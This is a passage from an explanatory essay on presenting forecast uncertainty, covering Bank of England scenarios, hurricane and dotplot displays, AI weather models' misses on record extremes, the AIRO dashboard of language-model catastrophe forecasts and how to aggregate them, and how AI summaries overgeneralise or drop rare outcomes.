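| Weaker demand | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The adverse scenario assumes that oil costs about 30% more than in the central projection and natural gas a little over 50% more. Workers and companies respond by pushing up wages and prices more strongly. In one of the Bank's simulations, interest rates would need to average 0.7 percentage points higher than in the central projection. In the weaker-demand scenario, they could average 0.5 points lower. A business with debts can use this information, which a fan chart cannot provide.

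However, the Bank of England gives neither scenario a probability. The adverse scenario is also not an extreme case, since its inflation rate at the end of 2027 is only half of Britain's October 2022 peak of 11.1%. Readers who took the two scenarios as the limits of what could happen would make the same mistake as the people in Grand Forks who treated two river forecasts as a minimum and a maximum.

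The Bank has also kept its fan charts, despite Bernanke's advice, but it no longer tilts them to reflect the committee's view of the risks. In September 2026 the committee judged that inflation was more likely to exceed its forecast than to fall below it. The fan chart published in November was not designed to show this imbalance. Readers have to find it in the text and the scenarios, so those who see only the chart may now learn less about the risk of high inflation than before.

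### The case against scenarios

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank. Several were reluctant to lose the fan charts, though some agreed that they needed improvement. Charles Goodhart observed that so many scenarios are possible that choosing a few is even more arbitrary than adjusting a fan. Kate Barker thought the charts had probably outlived their time, but doubted that scenarios could easily convey uncertainty about how a known shock would spread through the economy.

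Aikman's response raises the problem of accountability. Over many years, anyone can check whether about 90% of outcomes fell inside a 90% fan. A scenario without a probability has no obvious equivalent check, because the Bank never said how often to expect it.

This is a strong argument for keeping the probabilities, but it applies mainly to the middle of the distribution. Suppose a forecast gives a disaster a 1% chance each quarter and the quarters are independent. If the forecast is right, there is a 67% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. If the true quarterly chance is 3%, there is still a 30% chance. A decade of good results is therefore weak evidence that the Bank has estimated the tail correctly.

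Aikman also asks how the Bank should choose its scenarios. One possibility is to run many simulations and look for the shocks that would cause the committee the most trouble, much as Fairbrother and colleagues chose the market outcomes that would hurt an investor. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but it requires a model that behaves realistically under extreme conditions. Bernanke found significant shortcomings in the Bank's main economic model, and Aikman notes that the Bank did not use that model to produce the fan charts.

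The Bank could make both formats more useful by drawing the adverse scenario on the fan chart, so that readers could see whether it lay inside the 90% band. Giving the scenario a rough probability, such as "about one in ten", would be harder to justify, because a detailed course of events has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. The Bank would have to give the probability of a broader event instead, such as inflation at least as high as in the scenario.

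Better charts might not have helped the Bank foresee the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Aikman and Barwell report the view of an economist who did not contribute to the collection that the Bank misjudged the state of the economy and the effects of its own bond purchases, and would have done so whether it had discussed its forecasts using fan charts or scenarios.

### Tracks, dots and animations

Researchers have tested several displays that replace the band with individual outcomes, which for hurricanes are usually a set of possible tracks. *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (Ruginski, Boone, Padilla and colleagues, 2016) compared three versions of the cone, a single line and a set of tracks. Each participant saw one display and judged how much damage the storm would do to an oil platform. People who saw a cone were more likely to believe the storm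 would grow, apparently because the cone widens with time.

People shown tracks largely avoid that mistake but are prone to another. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, found that people judging the risk at one location could give too much weight to a single track that passed over it. They may therefore think a town under one of the lines is in more danger than a town in the gap beside it, although the risks are almost the same.

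A display with hundreds of tracks is unreadable, so someone has to choose which ones to draw. In *Uncertainty Visualization by Representative Sampling from Prediction Ensembles*, Liu, Boone, Ruginski and colleagues (2017) developed a way to select tracks that overlap little and preserve the spread of the full ensemble. In their experiment, this method made viewers less likely to confuse uncertainty with storm size. But it is another form of scenario reduction, and a selection that represents the ensemble well overall can still omit the one track that leads to a major city.

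Dots work better than tracks for a single quantity, such as the arrival time of a bus. A quantile dotplot divides the forecast into equally likely parts and draws a dot for each, so readers can estimate a probability by counting. In *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Kay, Kola and colleagues compared dotplots with smooth probability curves and found that dotplots modestly reduced the variance of people's probability estimates, by a factor of about 1.15.

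Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they timed their trips to a bus stop. Participants who saw a quantile dotplot with 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than those who saw no uncertainty (with a 95% confidence interval of two to eight points). But missing a bus is a small and fairly common loss, and the experiment did not test whether people would prepare for a rare and ruinous one.

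Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested animations in which each frame shows one random outcome and viewers learn the probabilities by watching. These viewers compared two or three quantities much more accurately than people who saw standard charts, but there was little difference for most questions about a single quantity.

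### A 1% disaster among 20 outcomes

All these displays have trouble showing the invented river's 1% chance of rising to 9 m and destroying the levee. A display of 20 random outcomes has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of including no 9 m crest. When the crest does appear, it makes up at least 5% of the display, at least five times its true probability.

A quantile dotplot removes the element of luck but not the problem. With 20 dots, each represents 5% of the probability, and designers usually place it in the middle of its share. The last dot is then at the 97.5% quantile:

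| Display | Does the 9 m crest appear? |
|---|---|
| 20 random outcomes | 18% of the time |
| 20-dot quantile dotplot | No, the last dot is at 7 m |
| 50-dot quantile dotplot | No, the last dot is at 7 m |
| 100-dot quantile dotplot | Yes, as one dot |
| Animation of 50 random outcomes | 39% of the time |

At 2.5 frames a second, the animation in the table would last 20 seconds. To have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster, a viewer would have to watch for about two minutes, and the disaster might then appear for less than half a second.

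Seeing a few examples can also affect how people weigh a risk. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 people a series of choices between gambles. Half read a description of the probabilities, while the others learned about each gamble by drawing outcomes from it for as long as they liked.

One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36% of those who read a description of the options took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who drew samples. Those who drew samples behaved as if the large loss were less likely than it was.

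Part of the reason was that many people had never seen the large loss. They typically made about 15 draws, split between the two options. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48% chance of missing a loss with a 10% probability. Recent draws also had more influence than earlier ones, so people who saw the loss early could still discount it.

Viewers of a dotplot see all the outcomes at once and don't have to decide when to stop, so they may not make the same errors to the same degree. An animation is closer to the experiment, because people watch outcomes one by one and may look away after a few seconds.

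The simplest remedy is to state the rare disaster's probability and cost beside the display. Most of the Dutch homeowners in Robinson and Botzen's experiment were willing to pay for insurance when they saw a 1% flood risk stated this way. Adding an extreme track or dot by hand is riskier, because one outcome among 20 looks like a 5% chance. The added outcome needs a label with its true probability, and people's tendency to focus on individual tracks suggests that some would still overreact.

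### Records that AI weather models miss

A better display can only show outcomes the model produced. This is a particular concern with AI weather models, which are trained on past weather that may include nothing like the next disaster.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), by Zhang, Fischer, Zscheischler and Engelke, compared several AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the European weather centre's physics-based model. The AI models forecast ordinary weather very well but had larger errors than the physics-based model for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. They predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

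Those AI models each produce a single forecast. Newer ones can produce ensembles, and Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext2's ensemble missed far fewer of the 2022 heat records than the uncorrected European ensemble did. Much of the earlier weakness may therefore have come from training models to give a single, average-looking forecast. AI models also take little enough computing to run thousands of times, as in the huge ensemble that Risser and colleagues studied.

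A model may be able to forecast temperatures a degree or two above a local record and still be unable to forecast a storm much stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet with and without storms of categories 3 to 5, the three strongest on the hurricane scale, and then used each version to forecast real category 5 storms.

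All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall, so an ordinary test would not have revealed a difference. But the version trained only on weaker storms could not accurately forecast the strongest ones. Running it more times would probably not have helped, because it had not learned to produce such storms.

The researchers also removed strong storms from the training data for a single ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, but kept those from the rest of the world. The model trained on this data showed some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, although it had no examples from there. When a region's records are too short to contain its worst storm, examples from elsewhere can therefore partly fill the gap.

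## AI forecasts of global catastrophe, summarised by a median

An AI weather model trained without strong storms from one ocean can still learn from storms in others. Nobody has records of AI killing a tenth of humanity, so forecasts of that rest largely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that collects such judgements from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its headline figure is the median of four models' answers.

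### What the models forecast

In AIRO's main questions, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. According to the launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models estimate the probability of such an event from any cause, and of one with AI as the proximate cause. The deadlines run from six months ahead to 2100. The models also estimate the chance that AI will enable the disempowerment of humanity.

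Other questions cover the total harm from smaller incidents, such as human-caused epidemics and cyberattacks, at several levels of severity. The harm can pass a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

The institute picks the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, with at most one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute repeats the process every week.

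The table compares the medians from 10 September 2026 with those of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answered in May and June:

| Deadline | AI models, catastrophe caused by AI | Experts, catastrophe caused by AI | AI models, any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, about half the models' figures. The comparison is rough because the experts answered three months earlier and their question counted deaths over a five-year period.

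Each of these figures is the probability that deaths exceed a threshold, so two models could both answer 6% when one is forecasting extinction and the other a disaster that kills one person in eight.

### What the median hid at launch

For a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, the four answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, which is the midpoint of the middle two answers, so those two add up to 12%. The mean of all four is (1.5 + 12 + 7.5) / 4, or 5.25%. It is lower than the median because the answer furthest from the others was the lowest one, so the median did not hide an unusually high forecast.

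If the four models' forecasts had been 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 20%, the median would have been 0.15% and the mean 5.1%, or 34 times as high. As in the European epidemic projections, the median does not depend on how high the highest forecast is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), put it at 0.12%. A median of all 22 answers would depend mainly on which group had more members.

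AIRO publishes each model's forecast as well as the median, so a reader who looks beyond the headline can find forecasts that differ from it. Writing the headline as "6% (1.5–7.5%)" would show everyone else how much the forecasts vary, and would take little extra space.

### Median, mean or geometric mean

The median is useful because one blunder cannot move it far, and language models do blunder. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's forecasts vary from one run to the next, sometimes because the model misses a key fact and sometimes at random. If the 20% in the invented example came from a misread news story, the median of 0.15% is the better summary.

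Some epidemic forecasting hubs use the mean, also called a linear pool, which makes sense if any of the forecasters could be right and nobody knows which. With four forecasters, the mean is always at least a quarter of the highest forecast, so a single high forecast always affects the result, even if it is a mistake.

A third rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The combined odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds:

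(odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, which argues against this rule, considers two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%, whereas the mean of the probabilities is 5.5%.

Supporters of the geometric mean like that it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about the same size as the step from 1% to 10%. Another advantage is that if a new fact doubles every forecaster's odds, the combined odds double too. Its weakness is that one extremely low answer can drag the result down. If one of the 0.1% answers in the invented example changed to one in a billion, the combined figure would fall from 0.47% to 0.015%, while the mean would stay at about 5.1%.

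| Forecasts | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 4.5% | 5.25% |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 20% | 0.15% | 0.47% | 5.1% |
| 0.8%, 2%, 10% | 2% | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The last row comes from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), which gave these three estimates for unintentional biological and chemical risks. The group published all three with their range and the combined 2.6%, so readers can combine them using a different rule.

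The rule makes little difference to AIRO's 2050 figure but an enormous difference to the invented example. Someone has to examine the reasons behind an outlier, because no formula can distinguish a blunder from a forecast by the only forecaster who noticed a danger. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read several forecasts and give a final probability, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. They got better results from a supervising model that looked for the points in dispute and ran new searches to resolve them. Such searches can catch a misread news story but are unlikely to settle a dispute about what AI will be like in 2050.

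### Agreement among models trained on similar text

Close agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than it looks. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models had no web access. Kauk compared their answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question:

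| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5–15.8% |
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0–70% |

The choice of summary matters for the researchers' forecasts, whose mean is more than three times their median, but it makes almost no difference for the models' forecasts. This doesn't make the models' median a safer guide to the risk. Models learn from human writing, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements and may reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by further training. If so, training had already blended the views of alarmed and unworried people before anyone calculated a median, and publishing every model's answer would not recover their disagreement.

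A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra forecasters. If the errors of n equally accurate forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.8, four models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. With the same correlation, 241 models are worth only 1.25.

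Nobody has published such a correlation for AIRO's models, but there are reasons to expect a high one. All four come from two companies, and they search the same web, where they can find the same expert surveys and perhaps the dashboard's earlier forecasts. Adding weaker models may not help either. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question less than a team of professionals, while a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored 12.08 less than the professionals.

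Each model in Kauk's study also gave a 90% interval, which contained information that its best estimate left out. Raising the models' reasoning effort from medium to maximum barely changed their best estimates, but it raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 percentage points. Single answers were also unstable, and almost half of their variation came from differences between repeated runs of the same model at the same setting. Small weekly movements in a dashboard like AIRO may therefore mean very little.

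Forecasts from human panels have a wider spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts in LEAP's surveys, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Reporting only the median expert's forecast leaves out both sources of variation.

### Why a good forecasting record says little about rare disasters

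The Forecasting Research Institute bases its confidence in AI forecasts partly on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting ability, on which an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. Epoch AI explains that the test takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases of events, economic statistics and share prices. Most of these questions resolve soon enough for researchers to score the answers.

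On the test's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who answers 50% every time scores 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In Wilson's contest, both sides answered the same questions and the result was also a statistical tie, so the two are probably close on questions of this kind.

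Such scores reveal very little about forecasts of rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the error adds (p − q)² to the expected score. For a true probability of 1% and a forecast of 0.1%, this penalty is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008

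By comparison, forecasting 60% for an event with a 70% chance worsens the expected score by 0.01, about 120 times as much. A forecaster could understate the probability of every rare disaster tenfold and still score better overall by forecasting elections slightly more accurately.

The logarithmic score is stricter. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% then costs an expected

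0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) = 0.014

Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is about two-thirds of the penalty for forecasting 60% when it is 70%. The logarithmic score therefore gives the tail far more weight than the Brier score does. But the forecaster loses by understating the risk only when a disaster happens. In the 99% of cases when none does, a forecast of 0.1% scores slightly better than the correct 1%.

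As with inflation forecasts, a long period without a disaster is weak evidence about how likely one is. For each deadline, forecasters can also be asked only whether a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by then, and the answers overlap because a catastrophe before one deadline also counts for every later one.

Adjustments that improve ordinary forecasts can also make forecasts of rare outcomes worse. Alur and colleagues found that language models' probabilities lie too close to 50%, and corrected them with a formula that moves them further away. A simple version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, which may well be an improvement, but a forecast of 1% becomes 0.1%. The second change would barely affect the Brier score. However, if AIRO's models have the same bias towards 50%, their probabilities of catastrophe may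 be too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute says the benchmark result gives only "some basis" for believing that AI forecasts are now the best available, and it acknowledges that the forecasts on AIRO are different. Its project page presents automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones.

### A 5% chance that came true

Forecasts of AI progress have recently failed in a way that bears on these estimates. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize (Fortune, 2026). In September, an OpenAI system solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

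A 5% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. If forecasters are well calibrated, about one in 20 of the events they give a 5% chance should happen, and among 20 such independent events there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Judging forecasters only by the events that surprised them makes their record look worse than it is.

Still, one surprise can reasonably change someone's mind. Suppose an official had thought there was a 20% chance that forecasters seriously underestimated AI, in which case the true probability of a solution was 30%. After the proof, the chance that they underestimated it rises to

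(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%

The size of the shift depends on having a plausible alternative in mind beforehand.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

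These errors share a cause, the speed of AI progress, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated errors. Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In Epoch AI's review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, some forecasts for a programming benchmark were close to 90%, while the actual score was nearer 80%. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

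The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes problem is solved as officially written, but that the proof relies on an element many experts would leave out of the problem. The experts in Murphy and colleagues' survey gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast was December 2035. A proof could therefore count under the survey's wording but not under Metaculus'.

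None of this directly shows that forecasters have underestimated the risk of catastrophe. The proof is evidence about how capable AI has become, but AIRO's main questions also depend on what people do with AI and how well they control it. To apply the proof to those questions, forecasters have to estimate how much the risk would rise if AI advanced faster than expected.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

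AIRO asks for such estimates. Each model first forecasts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then the risk of catastrophe for different scores. In September the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a combined factor of 1.42. Multiplying the headline figure of 0.47% by this factor gives about 0.67%.

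This is useful because it shows part of what drives the tail. But the 75th percentile is not very extreme, since each model gave a one-in-four chance of a higher score. Asking about the 95th or 99th percentile would show more about the worst cases.

The expert panel considered a wider range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the slow scenario describes AI that is only a capable assistant in 2030, and the rapid one describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI:

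| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute says the risk is roughly five times as high in the rapid scenario. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is 12.5 times as high.

This helps after a surprise because it shows which assumption has changed. If these were the only two scenarios, the experts' overall figure of 0.3% by 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress. Doubling that chance to 48% after the Navier–Stokes proof would raise the risk to about 0.52%. This calculation is simplified, since the experts' medians need not be consistent with one another and progress could fall between the two scenarios.

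In an earlier LEAP survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. This is a forecast of the panel's opinion, not a probability of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, while thinking that everyone who chose it would be mistaken. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented the figure as a probability, but the institute corrected the wording after a critique of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

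Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

A conditional forecast also doesn't show cause and effect. Companies might reach a high capability score because they are racing and neglecting safety, and the neglect, rather than the capability, could be raising the risk. Holding down the score alone would then reduce the risk by less than the factor of 1.42 suggests. To study whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute's researchers use Freeciv, a strategy game they can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

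### Objections to a single probability

Some critics think forecasting AI catastrophe is misguided. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) observes that the usual way to check a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, which is unsatisfactory when the forecast is human extinction.

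Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, someone told only that the risk of catastrophe is 6% would not know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or for an AI system that escapes human control. The rationales behind AIRO's forecasts may help them decide, although AI-written summaries can also leave out rare outcomes.

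Numerical estimates at least show disagreements that words can hide. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration could have called the danger "small but serious" without noticing that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

The probability of a catastrophe depends on what counts as one. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict AIRO's 0.47%, because a catastrophe in the MIT survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

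Harford sees some merit in AIRO's lower thresholds, because people can observe smaller losses and perhaps learn something about larger ones. LEAP has a similar question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. Both groups give even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. That is soon enough to check the forecasts, but a good forecast of such events would be only limited evidence about a catastrophe ten million times as deadly, which might have quite different causes.

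## When an AI system writes the summary

The language models behind AIRO write a short rationale for each forecast, and a busy official might ask another model to condense those rationales into one page. Either the rationale or the summary can omit a rare disaster. Nobody appears to have measured this omission directly, but researchers have measured a related problem, in which a summary turns a narrow finding into a broad one.

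### Broader claims than the original

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. They collected 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles.

Two specialists classified the conclusions of every text as restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. A third researcher checked 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them, and mostly agreed. A summary counted as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than its source, even if that claim was true.

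Among the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a generalised conclusion. The share was higher in the models' summaries, and it usually rose further when the researchers asked for accuracy:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

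The second request, which told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

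For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This is a ratio of odds, not frequencies, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, about 55% of the models' would. The experts were writing for other doctors, and press officers might have overgeneralised more often.

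Some of the changes the specialists counted are mild. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralising summaries always equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. Saying that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats, when a study found that it "did not", will rarely hurt anyone.

Other changes are more serious. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omits the dose and the duration, and it adds a claim about safety that the original conclusion did not make. A short trial is poor evidence of safety because it can easily miss a rare side effect.

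### The missing test

These models are now old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models. It also appears that no one has tested whether summaries omit a low-probability harm stated in the original.

Accuracy checks don't show whether a summary has left out a rare outcome. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists compared 223 model-written statements with the 50 papers they came from and judged 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. A summary of the river forecast could mention only the 5 m and 7 m crests and still pass this check, because everything left in it would be true. Preference ratings have a similar weakness. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view that language models have largely solved summarisation, partly because models acting as judges can favour their own output.

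Researchers could easily measure how often an AI system omits a possible harm by inserting one with a stated probability into long reports, asking for one-page summaries and counting how many mention the harm. If all 300 summaries mentioned it, the true omission rate would probably be below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no omissions only 5% of the time. The test should vary the harm's probability and position, because a model might keep a 10% risk from the introduction but drop a 0.1% risk from an appendix.

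### Why a few scenarios tend to be typical ones

An official may instead ask a model to generate scenarios. The model will probably list familiar ones, partly because of how developers train it.

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it on human ratings so that it produces more of what people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text even when it is no better. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers to a question had the same correctness score, and found that raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful.

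Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the training then changes the probabilities as follows:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The researchers estimated α at about 0.6. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to likely ones.

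Suppose a model's first stage of training gave it the right probabilities for the invented river, and γ is 2. The chances of 5 m, 7 m and 9 m then change from 60%, 39% and 1% to about 70%, 30% and 0.02%. When asked for one scenario, the model would describe the 9 m flood that destroys the levee in about 1 of every 5,000 requests, instead of 1 in 100.

Asking an AI system the same question many times does not recover the ensemble's range of outcomes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to pick one of five options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Over 200 calls, it picked the most likely option practically every time, although the 5% option should have come up about ten times. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

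In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released the model at every stage of training, the error rose with each stage after the initial training. Mistral's model also got worse, although its developers describe a process without training on preferences, so training on preferences for typical text cannot be the whole explanation.

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones behave similarly. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso" when asked for a random city. They studied 14 models and found that raising the temperature is a poor remedy. It makes unlikely words more probable, both sensible and nonsensical, so the output starts to break down before much of the missing variety returns.

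Filtering out the least likely words also removes sensible answers, and the losses multiply with each step. If a filter discards 20% of the sensible continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the sensible answers remain possible. A disaster that requires several unusual events in a row, such as a freeze that cuts off gas and then power, may be especially easy to lose.

Narrow output is not always a fault, because users want it when a question has one correct answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which 40–79% of questions in a truthfulness test received answers with a single meaning after preference training. Models can also vary their output too much, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats as a second problem to correct.

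### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy, which they call verbalized sampling, that needs no new training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that even a model that favors typical responses will give a varied list when asked for a distribution, because a varied list is the typical response to that request.

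The researchers measured variety by how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are averages across several models:

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. But asking for a list accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse.

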